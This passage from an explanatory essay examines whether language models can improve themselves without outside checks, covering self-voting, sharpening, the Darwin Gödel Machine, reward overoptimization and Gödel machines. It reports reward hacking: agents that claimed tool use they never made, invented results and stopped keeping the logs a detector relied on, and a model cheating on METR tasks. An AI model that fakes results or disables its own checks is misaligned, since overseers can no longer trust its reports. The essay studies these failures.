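The same thing happens in much larger models with real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score about 50% of the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

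If the model could reject its own mistakes as well as it rejected those, about 87% of the answers it kept would be right. But the researchers supplied the candidates, and a correct candidate is valuable outside information. A model working alone must sometimes produce the right score itself, and it is presumably least likely to detect its own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether selecting among a model's own answers would help, so their results are compatible with the tiny gap on trivia.

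They also found that when they changed a fact and trained the models only on the new version, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new training text didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong. A model that judges its successors' knowledge could therefore pass a successor that repeats outdated facts.

### Sharpening

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can fail to give its most probable answer. Suppose a model starts a solution with algebra 60% of the time and geometry 40% of the time. Algebra leads to three different answers, each with an overall probability of 20%, while geometry always leads to a fourth answer, which therefore has a probability of 40%. A program that picks the most likely option at each step will start with algebra and end with one of the 20% answers.

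It is easy to compute the probability of a finished answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable of all possible answers is much harder. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows a fast method that always works.

They use "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model toward answers that score highly on a self-reward, which is some measure of the model's own certainty. In the version they analyse most closely, the self-reward for an answer y to a question x is the logarithm of the probability the original model gave it:

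r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each question, keep the most probable one and fine-tune on those. Another is to use reinforcement learning to maximise the average self-reward minus β times the successor's divergence from the original model. Ideally, this second method makes each answer's new probability proportional to π^(1 + 1/β). If β is 1, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In the algebra example, the geometry answer rises from 40% to 57%, and the others fall from 20% to 14% each. With a smaller β, the geometry answer gets closer to 100%.

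Sharpening adds no facts, so it helps only if the model's most probable answers tend to be the right ones.

Huang and colleagues had seven models answer each question 50 times, across six tasks, and selected the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. This often worked better than picking the most likely token at each step. They then trained some of the models on the selected answers, and the gains largely carried over to the successors. This is the simplest form of training on confidence, since the only signal was the model's own probability, without any test or tool.

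The method often misses good answers that the model rarely gives. If the model gives a good answer one time in a thousand, a batch of 50 has only about a 5% chance of containing one. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can partly overcome this by deliberately exploring unusual answers. Raw probability also favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so some versions of the self-reward adjust for length.

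### A vote among five answers

Agreement among a model's answers can play the same role as probability. Suppose every question has two possible answers. The model answers each question five times, independently, and the developer trains a successor to give the majority answer as often as five-way votes would produce it. If the model is right with probability p, the successor is right with probability:

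10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes. If p is 60%, the result is 68%. The successor's votes then produce a model that is correct 81% of the time, and the next model reaches 95%. On a question where p starts at 40%, the same process gives 32%, 19% and 5%.

Now suppose a test has 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second.

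| Model | First 70 questions | Other 30 questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| First successor | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| Second successor | 81% | 19% | 63% |
| Third successor | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Average accuracy rises by 14 points in three rounds without anyone checking an answer. It can never pass 70%, because the votes push the model toward whichever answer it already gave more often. The model also becomes more confident in its errors on the other 30 questions, where the original gave its wrong answer 60% of the time and the third successor gives it 95% of the time.

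If the original model had been mostly wrong on 70 questions and mostly right on 30, the same votes would have lowered its average from 46% to 32%, toward a limit of 30%. Agreement would have risen from 60% to 95% in both cases, so a developer who watched only the votes could not tell improvement from decline. To expect an improvement, the developer needs some reason to think the model is right more often than wrong on most questions.

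Voting also makes later correction harder. Five attempts at one of the 30 questions have a 92% chance of including a right answer at the start, but a 22% chance after three rounds. Someone who then obtained a reliable check would find far fewer right answers with it.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used voting to train a real model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without giving it the correct answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 maths problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer to that problem, and 0 otherwise. The program then adjusted the model's weights, and the next step used the updated model's votes.

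Accuracy on three competitions outside the training data roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched the one the model reached when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, the peak was about 75% of the final result from rewarding correct answers.

The reward jumped to its maximum as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. It received the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always agree. In the voting example, training could only strengthen the answer the model already preferred for each question. In a real model, all the questions share the same weights, so training can also lead the model to give a single answer to every question, which produces agreement on all of them.

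Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training at the peak, which they located using a held-out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, with true answers. This works well but brings in outside information. They also collected the original model's votes once and used them as fixed labels, which kept training stable and produced similar gains. With fixed labels, a model can't earn more reward by making its answers agree with one another. Training only on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities also delayed the collapse, without true answers.

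### Gains from random rewards

A model can sometimes improve when its rewards have nothing to do with its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a set of 500 maths problems after training with random rewards, and 29.1 points after training with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

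On average, random rewards should not favour any answer, so the gain needs an explanation. One proposed explanation is clipping, a common limit on how far one training step can change the probability of an output. Clipping can act unevenly and reinforce what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen included reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, since the rewards contain nothing it could learn from.

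Alternatively, the model may have already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a competition from 2025, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared. Other researchers argue that clipping has too little effect to matter and that the gains depend on the model's strength, because they have also seen gains outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping.

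*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests how the effect depends on what a model has already learned by applying correct and random rewards to versions saved during its training. Early versions barely improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards but gained little from random ones. With versions saved during mid-training, a further stage after the bulk of pre-training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. According to the paper, a model must acquire the relevant knowledge and then become able to draw on it readily before random rewards can bring the ability out.

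These results make the early gains from voting harder to interpret. Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B in all their experiments, so some of the improvement may have come from training itself, regardless of the votes. They did test the model on other competitions, including one from 2025. Anyone who reports that a model has trained itself should include a comparison run on the same problems with random rewards.

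### Labels that fit together

A model can also check whether its answers to different questions agree. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model labels a set of unlabelled questions, and a program resolves contradictions by choosing the most probable consistent labels. For example, the program would not label both "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Ann" as true.

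The program then splits the questions into groups. It trains a copy of the model on the labels for all but one group, uses that copy to relabel the remaining group, and does the same for each group in turn. After resolving any new contradictions, it trains the model on the revised labels and repeats the whole procedure. This tends to keep labels that can be predicted from the other labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this procedure and several related ones have matched fine-tuning on true labels. The paper calls the whole process semi-supervised because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

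That description seems right. If someone swapped every "true" and "false" in the example, exactly one of the two claims about Ann and Bob would still be labelled true, and the swapped labels might predict one another just as well. The pretrained model favours the correct labels because it has learned how people use the words. No test or tool checks whether a label is right, but the procedure relies on human text and on consistency rules that a person wrote. It would have more trouble with a systematic mistake that the model had learned. If a model has learned a false rule of grammar, for example, labels that follow the rule will be very consistent with one another.

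### Tests that the model writes itself

*Test-time Recursive Thinking* has the subtitle *Self-Improvement without External Feedback*, but most of the method's gain in programming came from running code. Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged. In each round, the model proposes a strategy for each attempt, writes solutions, picks the best one so far and notes what went wrong in the others. The notes go into the next round's prompt.

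The researchers gave two OpenAI models 203 hard programming problems, with two attempts per round for eight rounds. In the full version, each model also wrote tests for its solutions, a computer ran the tests, and the model used the results to choose among its programs.

| Version | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| With strategies and notes | 66.5% | 61.6% |
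| With self-written tests as well | 73.9% | 71.9% |

Running the tests made little difference to how many problems the models could solve at some point. In both of the longer versions, o4-mini wrote a correct program for about 78% or 79% of the problems. The tests mostly helped it recognise a correct program it had already written, reducing its failures to choose that program from 11.8% of cases to 4.9%.

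Nobody told the model whether a program was correct, but running the program still provided some outside feedback because the model did not control the result. The model's expected output for a function might be 12, for example, when the function actually returned 11 or the program crashed. The expected output could still be wrong, which is one reason the tests did not catch every mistake.

The method also reached 100% on 30 competition maths problems with two other models, which had no code to run. They kept notes on answers they had rejected and took a majority vote over 64 rounds. Zhuang and colleagues call this result preliminary because there were so few problems. The gain doesn't reach a successor by itself in either case, because each set of notes covers a single problem.

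### Asking a model to try again

The simplest way to use a model as its own judge is to show it its answer and ask it to fix any mistakes. Early enthusiasm for this faded after *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

A model can become less accurate by revising its answers, even if it fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. Suppose it answers 75% of questions correctly. When asked to revise, it fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains 5 points and loses 7.5, which leaves it at 72.5%. To break even, it would have to fix wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and a more accurate model would need a higher ratio.

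*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) attributes these failures to blind spots that the critic shares with the model that wrote the answer, and cites evidence that a separately trained critic improves reasoning. If a mistake comes from knowledge the model never learned, further self-criticism can't supply that knowledge.

The 2023 result concerned models that are now old, and it did not imply that self-correction fails on every task. Chen and colleagues report that self-correction is still somewhat useful when the model can check an explicit requirement, such as a length limit. They also found that most new systems base their criticism on something outside the model, such as search results or a program's output.

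In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) examined what happens when a model keeps revising its answer without outside help. He ran 144 sequences of ten rounds each on three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. Half the sequences had no outside help, while the rest had one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact, and then continued unaided.

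DeVilling mainly measured how much of the text changed from one round to the next, on a scale where 0 means identical. In the sequences without a check, the average change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. In the sequences with a check, the change rose by 28%, from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth.

These numbers show that the revisions became smaller and that the check made them larger for a while. They don't directly measure whether the answers improved, since a model that has found the right answer should stop changing it. DeVilling reports that accuracy on arithmetic and coding stayed the same or fell slightly without help. That finding is more relevant, but he gives no figures for it. In the unaided rounds, he also told the models not to add new information, which could itself have made the revisions smaller.

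The rebound is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Almost any new material in a prompt, even if irrelevant or false, might cause a model to rewrite more of its answer. Trowbridge and Cason addressed the equivalent problem by reading nonsense syllables to some of the people drawing lines in their experiment. A third group of sequences that received a useless sentence in round three would have shown whether the models were responding to the information or just to the interruption.

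DeVilling concludes that a model "cannot learn from recursion alone". This is true of facts the model has never encountered, but sharpening shows that a model can get better results from what it already has. His models had much less chance to do so because they worked on one draft at a time, and each new draft replaced the last whether or not it was better.

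## What does an outside check add, and how does it fail?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-rewriting coding agents by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, is a more careful loop than DeVilling's. It tests every new version with something the model does not control, and keeps the old versions in case the new ones turn out worse. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice, so their system makes the change first and then tests it.

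### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the harness around it. The model's weights never change. The agent can rewrite only its harness, which at first contains little more than a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. An archive holds this agent and, later, its descendants.

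Each round begins with the choice of a parent. The program gives every agent in the archive a weight, then picks one at random in proportion to the weights:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The weight rises with the agent's score and falls as it has more of these children. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves only 20% of the tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the program still picks it about half as often as the stronger agent with four children.

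Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's harness. The parent implements the proposal in its own code as an ordinary programming task, producing a child.

The program tests the child on a benchmark, either SWE-bench, which consists of real issues from Python projects, or Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, each child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it shows it can still edit code. Only the strongest agents attempt another 140, because the tests are expensive to run.

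Finally, the program adds the child to the archive if the child can edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The program discards children that can't edit code, since they couldn't make successors. So selection happens mostly when the program chooses parents, rather than when it decides which children to keep. One run on SWE-bench took 80 rounds over about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

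### What the loop gained

The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. The agents had changed the file tool to show chosen lines and replace exact passages, and had added a step that tries several solutions and has a model pick the best. Current models score far higher, but the important comparison is between harnesses that use the same model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed.

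| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the loop achieved almost nothing, although it ran the same tests. A bad change handicapped every later agent because the program had no earlier version to return to. Always modifying the best agent worked better but fell well short of the full system. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and a program that modified only the top scorer would have passed over them.

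The version where the starting agent makes every change is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. It used the same benchmark and archive, but the agent writing the changes never got better. Its score of 39% suggests that the full system gained something from having improved agents rewrite the code, which would be amplifying feedback. Child agents in the full system could also still edit code 51% of the time, compared with 32.5% in this version.

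But the evidence is thin. The full system cost about twice as much to run. Zhang and colleagues repeated it three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report only one score for each of the other versions. The version without an archive also produced working children only 32.5% of the time, even though its agents rewrote themselves.

The Polyglot results also show how selection inflates a score. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Picking the top scorer from dozens of agents tends to favor one that was good at those particular tasks, or lucky on them.

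Some of the improvement carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench harness scored 59.5% and the starting one 19.0%. The best Polyglot harness, which the loop had tested with o3-mini, helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Much of that harness seems to have suited only o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise.

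### Programs that speed up AI development

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves only its own harness. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses a similar loop to improve other people's programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and a database stores promising versions for later proposals to build on.

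Some of those programs were part of the infrastructure for building AI. One, a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another, a faster routine for multiplying matrices, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as a case where discovered algorithms feed back into AI development.

These problems suit an automatic evaluator well because a computer can measure a routine's speed and compare its output with the old routine's. The gain also speeds up training of the next model, so the loop amplifies itself a little. A training run that took 100 days would take 99, which is worth a lot of money but would hardly change the pace of research.

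### Models that set their own problems

In both systems, people supplied the problems. A chess program that plays against itself does not need people to do this, because each game is a new problem and the rules determine who won. Researchers have tried to make language models similarly independent by having them write their own exercises. They often call this "zero data" training, although the models have already learned from human text.

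*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses short computer programs as exercises. The model writes a program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. The executor checks the answer. The model also gets a reward for setting exercises of the right difficulty. The reward is 0.75 for an exercise it solves in 2 of 8 attempts, and zero for one it solves every time or never.

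*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a model, a challenger that writes maths questions and a solver that answers them. The solver's most common answer counts as correct, as in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, so nothing outside the models checks the answers. The challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one.

Suppose the solver answers a question eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times, when the right answer is 15. R-Zero would reward the five wrong attempts. If the question were a program in Absolute Zero, the executor would print 15, and Absolute Zero would reward the three right attempts. The model in Absolute Zero selects which program to run but cannot change what that program prints.

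R-Zero's challenger looks for questions that split the solver's votes, but a split vote is weak evidence of the right answer. A confusing or impossible question can split the votes just as well as a good one. Huang, Yu and colleagues checked the majority answers with a stronger model and found that about 79% were right in the first round and 63% in the third. The executor's answers, by contrast, don't become less accurate as the exercises get harder.

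Both methods improved the models they trained. R-Zero raised one small model's average on maths benchmarks by about 6.5 points, so a majority vote can be good enough for a few rounds. But its labels were getting worse as training went on, which makes it doubtful that many more rounds would help. Absolute Zero does not have this problem, but its executor works only on exercises that a program can express, and it can check whether an answer is right but not whether the exercise was worth learning from. The two methods also differ in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to show how much the executor contributes.

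### Does it matter who writes the test?

*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the check, because it varies the source of the score while keeping the rest of the loop the same. A language model describes in plain English what each function in an existing program does, then tries to rebuild the program from these descriptions without seeing the original code. When the rebuilt code fails a test, the model identifies what the description left out and revises it. The descriptions improve while the model's weights stay fixed.

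The model also helps write the tests. It proposes inputs, and a computer runs the original program on them to find the expected outputs. For example, the model can propose 2.5 to test how a function rounds, but the original program determines whether the expected output is 2 or 3.

Cheng and colleagues ran the loop with several kinds of score, using GPT-4o each time. They then counted how many tests from a separate, hidden set the rebuilt code passed.

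| What scored the code during the search | Hidden tests passed at the end |
|---|---|
| The hidden tests themselves | 94.8% |
| Tests with inputs from the model | 93.2% |
| A much smaller set of such tests | 87.5% |
| A model's verdict, without running the code | 73.6% |

Who wrote the tests made little difference. Using the model's tests instead of the hidden ones lowered performance by 1.6 points, while replacing tests with a model's verdict lowered it by 19.6. Even a sparse set of executed tests did much better than the verdict. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a system can propose its own feedback as long as the feedback comes from running something.

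That conclusion is a little too broad, because the model giving the verdict also had less information. It compared the code with the description, so code that faithfully followed a wrong description would look right. The executed tests drew on the original program, which already contained every correct answer, much as the open loops in Zenil's experiment received true bits. Someone writing a new program has no original to run, so the model would have to supply the expected outputs itself, as it did in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, and some would be wrong.

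The verdict was also useful. The full method started at about 41%, so a loop guided only by a model's verdict still seems to have made more than half of the possible improvement.

These results fit Chen and colleagues' ranking of checks, which runs from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself. They observe that self-training works where answers are easy to check, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. Models that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judgements, and automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

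The ranking is qualitative, since nobody has put the checks on a common scale, and some of the pattern may have causes other than the quality of the checks. Code and mathematics also have plenty of training material and give results within seconds, which would help a loop even if its checks were mediocre.

A high rank also means only that a check is hard to game, whether or not what it tests matters. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of a theorem that nobody cares about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification takes the objective as given, and treat the choice of what deserves evaluation as a separate problem.

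### Finding the part that went wrong

Most tasks have neither a proof checker nor an original program to run. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the food-delivery company Keeta built an improvement loop for customer service, where no test can certify that a whole conversation went well. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of its own, CARE-31B, that would keep learning from its mistakes.

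Different parts of the system can cause a bad conversation, and the conversation alone doesn't show which one did. If a customer gets the wrong refund, the model may have misread the rules, the written rules may have been out of date, or the payment tool may have failed. Retraining the model would make sense only in the first case. In the others, it could teach the model to distrust a correct rule or a working tool. The loop therefore includes a step that assigns each failure to the model or to another component, and staff repair the other components directly.

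When CARE-31B is at fault in a conversation, an outside model finds its first wrong decision and writes a small correction. One copy of CARE-31B then sees the diagnosis and the correction, another sees only the conversation, and training moves the second copy's choices toward those of the first. CARE-31B produces both the mistakes and the choices it is trained toward, but the outside model identifies what was wrong.

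A new version must pass several checks before it replaces the old one. It handles simulated customers, and the simulator checks its own records to see whether a refund took place, whatever the model told the customer. An outside model also inspects these conversations. If the combined score at least matches the current version's, the company compares the new model with GPT-5.4 on real customers, and a person makes the final decision.

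Over five rounds, the share of CARE-31B's conversations in which inspection found a failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy in the simulation rose only from 93.0% to 94.1% and stayed below GPT-5.4's. Training targeted the kinds of failure that the inspecting model reports, so the fall in failures may partly reflect CARE-31B learning what that model flags. The users' own ratings are better evidence. Their satisfaction with CARE-31B started 4.6 percentage points below their satisfaction with GPT-5.4 and was 1.7 points above it in the latest period.

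The first version of CARE-31B shows why the company needed more than one measure. Before the loop began, Jiang and colleagues trained it on old conversations handled by GPT-5.4. It completed many more simulated cases than the untrained model, but inspection also found more failures in its conversations.

Even accurate corrections did not guarantee improvement. When Jiang and colleagues used them for ordinary fine-tuning, training collapsed. When they used another common method, training a model to prefer the corrected decision to the original one, the model handed customers over to human staff immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

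SpecForge ran into a related difficulty, because improving the description of one function could break the code for another. When Cheng and colleagues revised one description at a time in random order, the share of tests passed fluctuated between about 45% and 54%. Their full method first fixes the functions that others depend on and keeps several sets of descriptions that are good in different ways. Without the ordering, the share of functions it rebuilt correctly fell by 18.6 points. The tests were equally accurate in both cases, but a function could fail because of a mistake elsewhere.

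### When the score and the goal come apart

A loop can also fail because its check, however objective, does not quite measure what its designers want. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. The familiar version of his observation, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

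Averaging repeated tests reduces random noise but not a proxy's systematic mistakes, which are the same every time and which a strong search will find.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting millions of human judgements would be too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which scores answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies, then selected answers by their proxy scores. As they selected more strongly, the proxy scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

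In one version, a program generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best. The true gain followed a simple formula:

true gain = d(a − bd)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the answers from those the model would normally give. For this method, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and b reflects how quickly its errors offset that help. The gain peaks when d is a/(2b) and returns to zero when d reaches a/b.

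Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true gain of 0.83, and choosing the best of about 150 gives the maximum, 1. The best of 22,000 gives only 0.75. The best of 24 million gives no true gain, even though its proxy score is higher than in any of the smaller searches. Gao and colleagues found that with larger proxies, more selection was possible before the true score fell. So a system that becomes better at searching needs better checks, because a check that is good enough for a weak search may be too poor for a strong one.

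In reward hacking, a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep exploits as well as real improvements.

This happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine when Zhang and colleagues used it on a different problem. Their agents sometimes reported using a tool when they had not, and invented the result. The researchers wrote a check that searched the agents' records for signs of this, and ran the loop for 150 rounds to reduce the false claims. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it was still inventing results. It had stopped keeping the records that the check relied on, so the check could no longer detect them.

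Zhang and colleagues had hidden the check's code from the agents, and they found that such exploits were more common when the code was visible. They caught this one by reading the agent's changes, and a loop without human review would have treated the agent as its best.

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a system is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave horizons from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. If a developer used the more generous scoring to choose between successors, one that cheated more often could easily beat one that did better work.

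The usual protection against a failing proxy is a second measure that the loop does not optimise. *A-Evolve-Training* reports that its system, which automates model training, detected that the development score guiding its search no longer tracked an external score, and changed how it searched. So a system can sometimes detect that its proxy has stopped working, as long as it has something to compare the proxy with. But a loop that changes its search whenever the external score is poor has begun to optimise that score too, and may eventually need another score as a check.

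### Can the evaluator improve as well?

If better systems need better checks, one option is to improve the evaluator along with the system. Song and colleagues tried this by updating a model's judgements together with its answers, and the gains still ran out within a few rounds. However, they had no check outside the model on whether the new judge was better than the old one.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system evolves coding agents, paper writers or proof writers, together with the evaluators that judge them. It divides the search into epochs. Within an epoch, one fixed evaluator scores every agent, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, new evaluators compete on what the paper calls the anchor, a set of cases with known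 answers, such as papers that people have accepted or rejected.

At the end of an epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on its record. An evaluator that got 8 out of 10 cases right has an estimate of 0.53, while one that got 70 out of 100 right has 0.62. The second would win, because a short run of successes could be luck. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps those from other sources, such as executed tests.

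In programming, the evolving evaluator is a code reviewer that works alongside ordinary tests. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, while the best from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra with little time to reason, and the model solved 68.8% with a standard harness. The two searches' scores are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test had about 28 tasks and that the best agents' scores differed by only two tasks.

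The system also wrote scientific papers, for which no automatic test exists. Four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of its papers on average, up from 21.8% with a fixed evaluator. One of the four came from the same search, but the other three also accepted more papers. However, one reviewer accepted only 5% of the papers, while another accepted 86% of the same ones. No person reviewed any of them, so the experiment shows that the system got better at writing papers that AI reviewers accept, including some reviewers it had not trained against, but not that the science improved.

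The advantage is less clear with mathematical proofs. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 marks out of 7 and a human-designed method averaged 4.07, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4. Without the marks from the system's own grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively.

An outside check doesn't need another check above it to be useful. Thorndike's experimenter could improve people's line-drawing with a ruler that nobody had certified, because the ruler only had to be more accurate than the people drawing the lines. A sceptic can object that an evaluator only moves the problem, since something has to check the evaluator, and so on without end. Iacob and colleagues' system reasonably ends this chain of checks at the anchor, which does not depend on any of the evaluators.

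But an anchor helps only if its cases are like the ones the evaluator will face. The known decisions came from people, while the evaluator had to judge papers written by AI. The best reviewer from the search with a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues considered this a bias, so they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates.

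The stricter reviewer was less accurate on the anchor, at about 80%, than the lenient one. Going by the anchor alone, the system would have chosen the lenient reviewer, which favoured AI-written papers. The researchers overruled the anchor because they believed a good reviewer should be equally strict with AI-written and human-written papers. They may well be right, but nobody had established that the rejected papers were bad, so the new standard came from their judgement and not from any result.

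Iacob and colleagues accept that a fixed anchor may also limit how good an evaluator can become. If the anchor's labels contain mistakes, an evaluator better than the labellers would lose marks for disagreeing with them, and the system might discard it. The loop would need results that arrive later to recognise such an evaluator. For a code reviewer, these could show which approved changes caused faults. For a reviewer of scientific papers, they could show which findings other researchers reproduced, and might take years to collect.

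## Can a change be proved better before it is tried?

A loop that has to choose a successor today can't use results that will take years to arrive. It could avoid the wait by proving that a change will help, much as a mathematician can prove a statement about all whole numbers without checking each one. A system that aims to do well over its whole lifetime can't compare two ways of behaving by fully testing both, because testing the first would take the whole lifetime.

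In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives this as one of his reasons for preferring proof. The Gödel machine is the most complete design for a system that uses proof to improve itself.

### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with a program, p, that has two parts. A problem solver interacts with the outside world, and could be any ordinary reinforcement learning method. A proof searcher searches for improvements to p, including improvements to the searcher itself. It produces candidate programs that would rewrite p, along with proofs about the effects of those rewrites.

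The proofs start from axioms that people have written into p. These describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, what counts as reward or cost, how the environment may respond, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's starting state, including its own code. The last group defines the utility function, which is typically:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life. E is the expected value, given the machine's current state and whatever the axioms assume about the environment.

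The searcher tries to prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the candidate now) > u(keep running p)

When the machine finds a proof, it runs the candidate, which may rewrite all of p. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a valid rule or recording an observation, so a faulty step in the reasoning can't make the machine switch.

The Gödel machine therefore still has an outcome measure. This is a utility function as explicit as a benchmark score, but the machine applies it to predicted results instead of observed ones. Observations can also enter the proofs, because the proof searcher can read the machine's memory, including inputs from outside, and add what it finds as a fact. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

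### What "optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that every switch the machine makes is "globally optimal", but this claim is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 10 points a day. The searcher finds a candidate that would earn 12 points a day but would delete the searcher, so switching is worth 1,200 points. Suppose the axioms also imply that 20 more days of searching would produce a program that earns 16 points a day. Not switching is then worth 20 × 10 + 80 × 16, or 1,480 points, so the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. If the candidate instead left the search running at full speed, switching would be worth 20 × 12 + 80 × 16, or 1,520 points, and the machine could switch to it.

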